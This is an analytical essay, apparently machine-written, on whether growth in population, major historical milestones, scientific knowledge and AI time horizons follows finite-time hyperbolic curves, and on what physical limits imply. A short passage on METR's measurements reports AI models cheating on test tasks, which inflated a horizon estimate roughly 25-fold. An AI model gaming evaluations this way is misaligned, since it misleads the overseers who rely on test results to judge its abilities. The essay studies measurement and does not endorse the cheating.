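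Estimates of output are also a problem because economists often assume, as in Kremer's model, that income per person hardly changed before about 1800, which makes output before then little more than population multiplied by a constant. In *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a historian of the ancient world objects to economists' claims that income per person did not grow before 1800 or 1900.

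Garfinkel goes further, arguing that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. He also cites radiocarbon research suggesting that the arrival of farming caused separate accelerations in different regions, which is hard to reconcile with a single smooth curve for the whole world. He thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in earlier eras was irregular, with a rough upper limit in each era. *A note on historical economic growth*, a comment on the same debate, still describes accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

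Garfinkel mainly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the level, which is the case φ = 2. A commenter in the debate replies that whether φ is above 1 matters more. If φ is 1.55, as Roodman estimates, the growth rate was not strictly proportional to the level, but the curve still diverges in finite time.

### Telling a hyperbola from a few steps

The two readings differ most on whether the growth rate changes within an era. On von Foerster's curve, population growth rises from 0.05% a year in AD 1 to 0.23% in 1600. In Hanson's farming stage, output grows at a constant 0.08% a year. Over those sixteen centuries, population grows by a factor of 4.7 on von Foerster's curve, while output grows by a factor of 3.4 in Hanson's model.

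These multiples are so close that a single ancient population estimate can decide between them. Johansen and Sornette start from 300 million people in AD 1, and their population does not double until after 1600, which is too slow for either pattern. If there were only 95 million people in AD 1, as von Foerster's formula implies, a rise to 600 million would be too fast for both. Better evidence would have to show how growth changed from century to century within the farming era and come from sources, such as archaeology, that are not already based on a smooth curve.

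Researchers also need to say how far a model may miss the data before it counts as wrong. One commenter in the debate over Garfinkel's article explains that any curve fits any record if an unspecified error term can account for the differences. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, would be too low in every later year. A statistical test should count such consistent misses as evidence against the curve. It should also allow for the extra adjustable constants in a model with several stages.

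Another test is to fit a model to early data and see how well it predicts later data. Roodman's model, fitted only to output between 10,000 BC and 1700, gives about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. This is a mild sign that growth comes in steps. The long period of steady growth that followed in the leading economies also fits a step better than a hyperbola, but it would fit equally well with smooth acceleration that ended when people began to have fewer children.

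*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (March 2025 version) fits hyperbolas to population from 1000 to 2020 and to world output from 700 to 2018. These fits don't settle the question, because the evidence is largely straight lines on log-log graphs, and Roodman points out that on such a graph even the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations". The paper also proposes a mechanism, combining old things into new ones, as in Weitzman's model of ideas, but finds that it diverges only if time is continuous.

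It also includes the number of US patents, which is closer to a measure of knowledge than population or output. Patents multiplied very rapidly until about 1860, and their number has grown exponentially since then.

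## Can the pace of major events become infinite?

Big History researchers compile lists of turning points, which measure the number of major events per year. This is a rate, whereas population and output are levels. If the rate becomes infinite, the total number of events may still be finite, depending on how steeply the rate rises.

### An infinite rate with a finite total

Suppose major events arrive at a rate of c/(t* − t) a year, so that the rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Adding up the rate from a starting date t0 gives

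number of events = c·ln[(t* − t0)/(t* − t)]

This number grows without limit as t approaches t*, so infinitely many events happen before t*. But it grows very slowly. If c is 2, about 44 events happen between four billion years and one year before t*, and another 35 between then and one second before t*. That is fewer than 80 events in total, although by then they are happening at a rate of 63 million a year.

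If the rate is 1/√(t* − t) instead, it still becomes infinite, but only 2·√(t* − t) events remain at time t. A century before t*, there is one event every ten years and 20 remain. In general, a rate proportional to 1/(t* − t)^p produces infinitely many events if p is 1 or more, and a finite number if p is less than 1.

The finite case makes most sense for something that changes smoothly, such as the level in the first section, which rose from 5 to 10 while its rate of change became infinite. If only 20 events are left, one of them must be the last, so the gaps between them cannot shrink to zero. The formula can then describe only how likely an event is at each moment. The researchers below measure the pace by the gaps between events, so they can find an infinite pace only if there are infinitely many events.

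Even infinitely many events add up to infinite knowledge only if the gains from them have an infinite sum, as Ord's theorem requires.

### The lists of Modis, Kurzweil and Panov

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice might be biased, so he collected 13 lists containing 302 dates in total. The lists included Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline, one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and Modis's own. He grouped the dates into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

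Kurzweil used these milestones for one of the graphs in *The Singularity Is Near*, leaving out the Big Bang and starting with the Milky Way. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next, while Panov plotted the inverse, the number of events per year. If 50 years pass between two events, the rate is 1/50, or 0.02 events per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to both lists and looked for the curve and the date t* that best fit the data.

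| List | Rate of major events per year | R² | Date t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil, 27 events | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov, 20 events | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the rates that the curve accounts for. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, which leaves the simple hyperbola C/(t* − t). With C rounded to 2, the formula gives a rate of about one major event per billion years at two billion years before t*, one per thousand years around the time of Christ, and one per century around 1829.

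The rate, y, then follows dy/dt = y²/C, which is the power law with φ = 2. The number of events, n, rises only as A − C·ln(t* − t), where A is a constant. Moravec's model had the same form, in which computer speed followed a hyperbola and knowledge grew as the logarithm of computer speed.

Korotayev is surprised that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, since an exponential has no singularity. Kurzweil uses a graph of 1/x to explain mathematical singularities in the same book, a few pages after his graphs of the milestones. If he had recognised the pattern as hyperbolic, he would have had to reconcile it with his view that growth rates will stay finite.

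The constants near 2 overestimate the number of events. The first curve gives a total of about 40 events after the Milky Way over the period that the Modis–Kurzweil list covers, but the list has 26. The total is too high because Korotayev assigns the average rate over each gap to the start of the gap, when a rising rate is still below that average. He notes that the mathematician Alexey Fomin used the middle of each gap instead and got a constant closer to 1 for Panov's list.

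### Do people simply remember recent events better?

An obvious objection to this trend is that people list recent events in finer detail because they know far more about the last few centuries than about the Precambrian. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge the question of whether human perception creates the trend. When Korotayev first saw the lists, he seriously doubted the choice, description and dating of the events.

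The close agreement between the two curves persuaded him because Modis and Panov had worked independently. Panov's original article cites 30 sources, mostly Russian, and Modis cites none of them. Their lists also have only one event with the same name and date, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven revolutions, and few of them match.

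This answers the charge that the lists share sources, but their compilers could still share habits. Many of Panov's early revolutions are the beginnings of geological eras and periods, and geologists divide recent time more finely because more of its rocks and fossils survive. Modis's method has a similar effect. He sorted his 302 dates into intervals that become longer on a logarithmic scale further back in time, and chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster. Milestones chosen this way will be spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and such even spacing produces a hyperbola.

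The recent events also have the least support. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century, and Modis considers Sagan's dates distorted by the calendar format. The rate of events also depends on how they are grouped. Modis combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik into a single milestone, but counts techniques for starting fire as a milestone of their own. If he had counted the twentieth-century events separately, the rate for that century would be several times as high.

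Even the order of the older events is uncertain. In Modis's original list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, dating the taming of fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 years ago.

### Does the method produce the straight line?

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a hyperbola appears as a straight line with a slope of −1. The rates from both lists fall almost exactly on such lines, but the way researchers calculate the rates makes this hard to avoid.

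Suppose one event on a list comes a million years before t* and the next comes 100,000 years before t*. The gap is 900,000 years, nearly all of the remaining million. Whenever the next event is much closer to t*, the gap is about equal to the time remaining, so the rate is about 1 divided by that time, whatever the events are. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, every gap is between a third and three quarters of the time remaining until 2029. Differences of that size are barely visible on a graph that runs from ten billion years to less than a hundred.

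In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applied his method to the early universe and found that the rate of major transitions falls as 0.549/x^0.998, where x is the number of years since the Big Bang (R² = 0.999996). He concedes that this fit is too good, because each epoch is so much longer than everything before it that the definition of the rate almost guarantees the curve. He writes that it "does not seem to be a good test for a singularity trend".

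The paper proposes a different test: number the events and check whether the time separating them from the singularity changes by a constant factor from each event to the next. For the early universe, R² drops to 0.97 under this test. Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten random numbers, sorted and plotted against their ranks, also lie close to a straight line, usually with an R² above 0.9.

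The artefact does not explain everything, because events spread evenly over four billion years would not give a hyperbola. The lists do become denser towards the present. They are also more regular than a real hyperbolic process with some randomness would produce. If 26 events arrived at random at a rate proportional to 1/(2029 − t), Korotayev's method would typically give an R² of about 0.97, well below the actual 0.9989. Evolution and history may be unusually regular, but a simpler explanation is that people who list milestones tend to merge events that are close together and look for something to fill long gaps.

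Korotayev also cites calculations by Fomin that, in the human part of Panov's list, population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from one revolution to the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. He takes this as a sign that the two processes are closely related through the feedback between people and ideas in Kremer's model. But the factors must match if population follows the hyperbola C/(t* − t) and the gaps shrink by a constant factor as the revolutions converge on the same date, t*. Dividing the remaining time by 2.7 then multiplies population by 2.7. The match therefore adds little to the evidence for the two hyperbolas.

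*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also objects that the two patterns differ, because population itself followed a hyperbola, whereas only the rate of milestones does.

### How well do the lists fix the date?

The R² values mostly reflect the enormous range of the data, so they don't show that the dates are precise. Changing t* by a few decades makes almost no difference to the fit for events that happened millions of years ago. If one sets t* anywhere from 2000 to 2100 and refits the curve to the Modis–Kurzweil list, R² stays above 0.998. The date depends on the last few gaps between events, where the choice of events matters most.

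Other calculations give very different dates. Panov used his own list of events and fitted their dates instead of the rates, which put the singularity in 2004. Korotayev mentions that another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from a list of his own. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams made two calculations, which gave 1921 and 2025.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* refits both of Korotayev's lists and gets singularity dates of 2058, plus or minus 18 years, for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016, plus or minus 3 years, for Panov's. Part of the difference from Korotayev's results arises because the paper mistakenly counts Modis's milestones back from 2020, when Modis counted from 2000. Correcting this changes 2058 to about 2038, which is still 22 years from the date for Panov's list, compared with a gap of two years in Korotayev's fits.

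The paper also argues that a model with separate events has no singularity. To illustrate this, it forecasts milestones for 2045 and 2065, on either side of its singularity date of 2058. But each gap in this procedure is about two thirds as long as the one before, so the gaps have a finite sum and the forecasts converge on about 2103. Treating the events as separate only postpones the divergence here, as Ord's theorem implies for gaps that shrink by a constant factor.

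### Modis's logistic curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds is then proportional to 1 divided by the time until the next, a number that Korotayev instead uses as a rate per year.

He then plotted the jumps against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date, and compared two curves. In the first, the jumps grow exponentially from one milestone to the next. In the second, they rise to a peak and then shrink, following the bell-shaped curve of logistic growth.

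The exponential curve implies a singularity, because if the jumps grow by a constant factor, the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. After the last milestone, in about 1995, Modis's fit gives gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the infinite series adds up to 25 years. So a curve that is exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in time, and this one diverges in about 2020. This may help explain why writers confuse the two kinds of growth when they discuss these lists.

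The bell curve instead gives gaps of 38, 45, 69 and 124 years. Modis preferred it because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the other curve. These figures measure how compatible each curve is with the data, not the probability that it is right, and neither is low enough to rule a curve out. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the milestones can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a sequence ending in a singularity.

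Later events favour Modis, by his own count. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 appeared. The bell curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

In his newer work, Modis counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years earlier than the bell curve predicted. It came 28 years after the previous milestone, and the two gaps before that were 46 years each, so the milestones have come closer together again. Modis had put the peak in the growth of complexity at about 1990 and now puts it around the present. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the next comparable milestone in 2050–2052. He fitted the new bell curve to only 13 milestones,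 with an R² of 0.980, and describes the approach as only a rough guide. Someone with different criteria for milestones could easily find more of them since 1995.

### An inflection instead of an explosion

Taken literally, Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list implies nearly one event a year in October 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and his curve for Panov's list implies several a year. Korotayev never expected this, and reads t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows over the long term. His main reason is that world population followed a similar curve towards almost the same date but left it in the early 1970s, decades before that date. He thinks the pace of major events has also begun to slow, and cites research on slower technological and economic growth. Panov, too, later studied a slowdown in science and technology.

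The lists cannot show this slowdown. Each contains only one event after 1970, and Korotayev's curves fit them almost perfectly up to the end. Evidence for an inflection must come from other data, such as the population record.

The equation does not predict an inflection either. It has no term for limited resources or anything else that could slow the process, so it gives no reason to expect a slowdown to start at t*. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* raises this objection to every reading of t* as a warning of deceleration. Korotayev could reply that a real process must leave the curve before t* if the pace of events has any upper limit, but this only sets a latest date for the change. The pace might level off at a high rate instead of falling, and Korotayev and LePoire list further acceleration, a slowdown, a plateau and a collapse as possibilities that researchers still debate.

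## Does divergence depend on how knowledge is measured?

Knowledge has no natural unit. Neither do milestones, which is why Modis could count the transistor and the structure of DNA as one milestone or as two. Knowledge appears in the growth models as a variable, A or W, with an equation, but anyone who wants to test the equation has to choose something to count, and the candidates grow at very different rates.

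### What one could count

Stored bits are easy to count, but the count includes copies and noise. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter points out that a library containing every possible book has no information content, despite its size. Deleting duplicate files reduces the number of stored bits without reducing what anyone knows.

Publications are the usual measure of knowledge because the records go back centuries. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and counted the papers published up to each year. The total grew by 4.10% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years, but the rate varied.

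| Period | Yearly growth in total publications | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

Growth was faster at the end of the record than at the beginning, as it would be on a hyperbola. But most of the increase in the growth rate came before 1881. At the rates in the table, the total rose about 370-fold between 1881 and 2018, yet growth at the end of that period was still slightly slower than during the Industrial Revolution. If φ were 1.1, a rise that large should have made the growth rate 1.8 times as high. Bornmann and colleagues found that an exponential fitted better than an S-curve, and a series of exponentials better still, but they did not try a divergent curve.

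More recent figures show a similar pace. Researchers worldwide published 2.19 million articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, according to *Discovery* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. Annual output grew by 4.9% a year, and most of the growth came from China and India.

The number of papers is a doubtful measure of knowledge, because researchers can split one finding into several papers. Bornmann and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which found that individual scientists publish no more than they did a century ago when co-authorship is taken into account. The growth in papers therefore mostly reflects growth in the number of scientists, which is an input to research.

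Fraud could create a false acceleration in article counts. NCSES cites an estimate that the output of paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake articles, doubles every 1.5 years. Suppose paper mills produced 1% of all articles in 2024, and their output and honest output each kept growing at its current rate. By 2034 paper mills would produce 39% of articles, and total output would be growing by more than 20% a year, even though honest research had not sped up.

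### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher wanted to count only important findings. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarises the argument of Rescher's 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady pace while the resources for research grow exponentially. He inferred that the number of discoveries, F, rises only with the logarithm of the resources, R:

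F = a·log R

Suppose each doubling of the research budget brings ten more first-rate discoveries. If raising the budget from $1 billion to $2 billion brings the first ten, the next ten require a budget of $4 billion and the ten after that $8 billion. Rescher returned to this law in *Epistemetrics* (Rescher, 2006), a broader attempt to quantify knowledge, including knowledge outside science.

His inference depends on how people decide what is first-rate. A committee that awards the same number of prizes every year will find linear growth whatever scientists achieve. And if discoveries rise steadily while spending grows exponentially, that doesn't show that the spending causes the discoveries, which might have come at the same pace with half the money.

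If Rescher is right, the number of first-rate discoveries could still become infinite in finite time, but only if research resources did too. Suppose resources follow 50/(50 − t), with t in years, and each doubling brings ten discoveries. Scientists would make the first ten by year 25 and only about 306 by one second before year 50, so infinitely many would have to come in the last second.

Economists infer A from productivity instead of counting discoveries, which leaves out knowledge that does not raise output. AI researchers usually measure performance on tasks, but they disagree about whether intelligence is the ability to do many tasks or, as François Chollet argues, the ability to learn new ones efficiently.

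### Changing the scale

Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems knew more, they would still have to decide how much more, and Ord thinks researchers neglect this problem. He gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are a logarithm of players' strength, and strength determines the odds that one player beats another. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third each year, which is exponential growth. The program's progress can therefore be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure.

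Whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. A divergence date depends less on the scale, because if a quantity passes every finite value by year 50, its logarithm does too. The table shows this for the curve A = 50/(50 − t), and also includes a third scale, 1 − 1/A, which cannot exceed 1.

| Year | A | log A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
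| 25 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 50 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| One second before year 50 | 1.6 billion | 21.2 | 0.9999999994 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

On the third scale, the hyperbola becomes a straight line, t/50, which reaches 1 in year 50 without accelerating. An exponential on this scale would approach 1 but never reach it, so the two kinds of growth still differ on a bounded scale.

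The returns exponent is less robust than the date. If B = A^p and A follows the power law, then B also follows a power law, with the exponent

1 + (φ − 1)/p

If φ is 1.2 for A, it is 1.1 for A² and 1.4 for √A. Squaring A halves φ − 1 and doubles the growth rate, so t* stays the same. Taking the square root does the reverse. Rescaling of this kind therefore changes how far φ is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1. This is another reason not to compare the estimate of 0.8 for computer chips directly with the −1.7 for the US economy.

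A change of scale can also create a divergence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* describes a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. If we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program becomes infinitely intelligent when it reaches perfect play. Hutter prefers the original scale, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. But he concedes that a tiny advantage might sometimes be decisive, as a split second is in a race.

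Measuring time by a different clock can make a divergence disappear. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. But AI researchers running on those computers experience every doubling of speed as two years of work, so by their own clock growth is exponential and never diverges. Hutter argues that if their whole virtual world sped up with them, they would notice only the outside universe slowing down and finally stopping.

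### Coordinate and essential singularities

Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, and engineers reduce this chance by the same amount every month until it reaches zero after 50 months. The mean time between failures starts at 100 hours. It reaches 200 hours in month 25, 5,000 in month 49 and infinity in month 50, when the machine becomes 100% reliable.

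Forethought's study uses this measure to show that a quantity can become infinite without paradox. On the percentage scale, the improvement is simply complete in month 50, although few real machines achieve perfect reliability.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole in which some quantities became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists needed decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, a product of the coordinates he had used. At the centre of the black hole there is also an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes. (This sense of "essential" differs from the one in complex analysis, which Ulam may have had in mind.)

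A more familiar example is the Mercator map, which places the North Pole infinitely far up the page. Someone who travels north to the pole at a constant speed therefore covers an infinite distance on the map in a finite time, although the distance over the ground is finite.

Changing the scale is not enough to dismiss every divergence. The formula 1 − 1/A puts any unbounded quantity A on a scale that ends at 1, but if A is the number of researchers, 1 still represents infinitely many researchers. If A is the mean time between failures, 1 represents a machine that never breaks down. The important question is whether such a state could exist. Physicists can also check whether the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite, since curvature does not depend on the choice of coordinates. There is no generally accepted equivalent for knowledge.

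A measure may also become infinite because it covers too little. Ord considers an AI system with unlimited effective compute, or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. He doubts that it would excel at everything, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such answers, the system might stop improving. The divergence date would then be when people had solved one class of problems, and a broader measure of intelligence could remain finite.

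### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress that could become infinite in this way. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The horizon is closely related to the mean time between failures. Suppose a model has a constant chance, h, of making a fatal mistake for each hour of human work a task requires. Its 50% horizon is then ln 2 / h, or about 69 hours if h is 1%. As h falls to zero, the horizon becomes infinite. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would mean only that the model is perfectly reliable on tasks of any length like those in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The horizon measures the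 length of tasks, not the speed of work, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily produce the rapidly shrinking generation times that Ord's theorem requires.

### The AI 2027 curve

The forecast *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, used METR's measure to estimate when AI would surpass the best human programmers. In one of its curves, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and the horizon doubles infinitely many times, becoming infinite, within 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

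This is the power law again, with a φ of about 1.15. Starting from a horizon of H0, the curve is

H = H0·(45/(45 − t))^6.58

with t in months. The table compares it with steady doubling every 4.5 months, starting from a horizon of one hour.

| Month | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 24 | 150 hours | 40 hours |
| 36 | 40,000 hours | 256 hours |
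| 45 | infinite | 1,024 hours |

The forecasters had two main reasons to expect shorter doublings. First, going from one-month projects to two-month projects probably takes few new skills, whereas going from one day to two may take more. Second, an AI system that matched people on tasks of every length would seem to have an infinite horizon. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential never does. On this second argument, the divergence is a coordinate singularity, because it occurs when AI reaches human-level reliability.

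Later in 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He thought that the arguments for this curve were weak and that it fitted METR's past data poorly. He also objected that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start, and the formula confirms this. From a horizon of one hour, the curve reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in month 31. From a horizon of one second, which is 3,600 times shorter, it reaches 2,000 hours only ten months later, in month 41. Both curves diverge in month 45, but if each doubling were only 5% shorter than the last, they would diverge in month 90.

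Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes in the model, which the forecasters corrected, but he still considered shrinking doubling times plausible. He also acknowledged that METR's definition might not allow an infinite horizon even for a superhuman system. METR counts how often a system succeeds, and people also succeed less often at longer tasks, so an AI system could beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

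The forecasters' later *AI Futures Model* relates the horizon to effective compute instead of directly to the calendar. By default, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, so the horizon can become infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The date depends on how quickly companies reach that amount. This answers part of the criticism, since a slowdown in investment or research now delays the divergence. But the model still assumes that doublings get easier, and that assumption is still difficult to test.

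### How cheating affects the measurement

In 2026, METR estimated a single model's time horizon at 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. On the curve that diverges after 45 months, growth by that factor takes about the first 17 months. The two curves in the table do not differ by a factor of 25 until month 32. For most of the time before the supposed divergence, the choice of scoring rule would therefore affect the horizon more than whether it follows the curve that becomes infinite or the one that never does.

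Using the same rule for every model would not fully solve this problem. If newer models cheat more often, estimates that count cheating as success will grow faster than estimates that count it as failure. Doubling times might then shorten under one rule but stay constant under the other, even though both sets of estimates come from the same test runs.

The length of the tasks is another limit. As Ord notes, METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and METR warns that the tests cannot measure horizons beyond that. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore extrapolated from shorter tasks and is sensitive to small differences in reliability. If a model's failure rate is constant, raising its success on 16-hour tasks from 96% to 98% doubles its horizon from about 270 hours to 550, and 99% would double it again. In a test with twenty such tasks, each task changes the measured success rate by five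 percentage points. A model that completed all twenty would have an infinite estimated horizon, even though each task takes a person only 16 hours.

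## Do physical limits rule out infinite knowledge?

A time horizon can become infinite in a mathematical model, but people and machines need matter and energy to store and use knowledge. Physics limits how much information a piece of matter can hold, how fast it can compute, and how much matter anyone can reach by a given date. Together these limits rule out infinite knowledge in finite time, unless some unusual solutions of Einstein's equations turn out to be physically possible. They are much less useful for estimating how long a divergent model can stay accurate.

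### Storage, speed and heat

In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information in any region of space. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2π·R·E / (ħ·c·ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg applies this to one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, which can hold about 2.6 × 10^43 bits if its whole mass counts as energy. A hard drive that weighs somewhat less than a kilogram holds about 2.4 × 10^14 bits (30 terabytes), so there is room for about 96 more doublings.

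Computing speed also has a limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, even if it used all its mass as energy for computing.

Heat is a more immediate problem. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. In theory, a computer that never erases anything could avoid releasing this heat. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* argues that real computers cannot reach Landauer's minimum, and concludes that AI cannot cause explosive growth. But today's chips use far more energy than the minimum, and growth could be explosive while they approach whatever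 limit applies to them. The post does not estimate how far today's chips are from that limit.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect the Earth's finite capacity for heat to become the main bottleneck within decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. About 1.2 million one-gigawatt data centres would release 1% as much heat, which would noticeably warm the climate. If the world started with a hundred such centres and the energy per calculation stayed the same, computing could grow only 12,000-fold before reaching that point.

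Construction may be slower still. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the computing capacity that power, cooling and buildings can support with the amount that human-level AI would need. At eight times the need, software can advance from human-level AI to superintelligence without a shortage of computing capacity. At twice the need, a shortage slows this advance, and at three quarters, even human-level AI is delayed. These ratios are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

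### Expansion at the speed of light

A civilisation that ran short of matter and energy on Earth could look for more in space. But nothing travels faster than light, so after t years it could reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. As Sandberg points out, the volume of this sphere grows only with the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 it grows eightfold, while anything that grows continuously at 2% a year increases 485 million-fold. The resources within reach therefore cannot keep growing exponentially, let alone hyperbolically.

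At any date, the sphere has a finite radius and contains a finite amount of energy, so by Bekenstein's formula it can hold only finitely many bits. This rules out infinite stored knowledge by any fixed date, whatever equation its growth has followed until then. But the limits are very loose, and Sandberg thinks they exclude, at most, infinite storage.

Kurzweil estimated that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second, compared with roughly 10^26 for all human brains. He also speculated that a future civilisation might colonise other universes and so exceed any finite level of intelligence, and he compared this to a mathematical singularity. But exponential growth also eventually exceeds every finite level, so his scenario does not require anything to become infinite by a fixed date.

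### How late a ceiling takes effect

The table shows when three curves reach various ceilings. All start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The ceiling of 12,000 comes from the heat calculation, and the ceiling of 10^29 is roughly the ratio of the Bekenstein bound to a hard drive's capacity.

| Ceiling | φ = 2, diverges in year 50 | φ = 1.1, diverges in year 500 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
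| 12,000 | 1.5 days before t* | 195 years before t* | year 470 |
| 10^10 | 0.16 seconds before t* | 50 years before t* | year 1,151 |
| 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^-11 seconds before t* | 5 years before t* | year 2,303 |
| 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^-20 seconds before t* | 8 months before t* | year 3,339 |

With φ = 2, knowledge follows the curve until the last two days of a fifty-year period, whether the ceiling allows a 12,000-fold or a 10^29-fold rise. One might conclude that physical limits are too remote to matter.

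That would treat a property of the equation as a forecast. The ceilings take effect so late because a hyperbola with φ = 2 has almost all of its growth at the very end, and nobody has evidence that real feedback would keep working at that speed. Light travels only 5 millimetres in 1.6 × 10^-11 seconds. Much earlier, when the quantity has risen 10^10-fold, the next doubling takes 0.08 seconds, but light needs 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back. Researchers on opposite sides of the planet could not send a message and get a reply during that doubling. If computing started at the level of all human brains, the curve would reach Kurzweil's limit for the universe 1.6 × 10^-55 seconds before t*. This is far shorter than the Planck time of about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, below which physicists do not expect their present theories to hold.

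A floor on the generation time would stop the curve long before it neared any of the higher ceilings. With φ = 1.1, which is closer to most of the estimates for AI research, even a ceiling of 10^20 takes effect years before t*.

### A finite stock of facts

Knowledge might also stop growing because there is nothing left to find. Sandberg's logistic equation describes this case, with knowledge levelling off at K, the total that anyone could ever know. He suggests that the universe may be finitely complex and so contain a finite number of useful facts, and that the remaining ones get harder to find as people discover more. The "singularity" would then be a historically brief transition from a society with almost no technology to one with nearly all possible technology. Other things people value, such as culture, might keep growing afterwards.

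The argument depends heavily on the word "useful", because arithmetic alone contains infinitely many true statements. It is also hard to test while knowledge is far below its limit. When people know 1% of everything there is to know, the growth rate of knowledge is only 1% below its maximum, so the record would look exponential whether or not K was finite.

### Is intelligence bounded?

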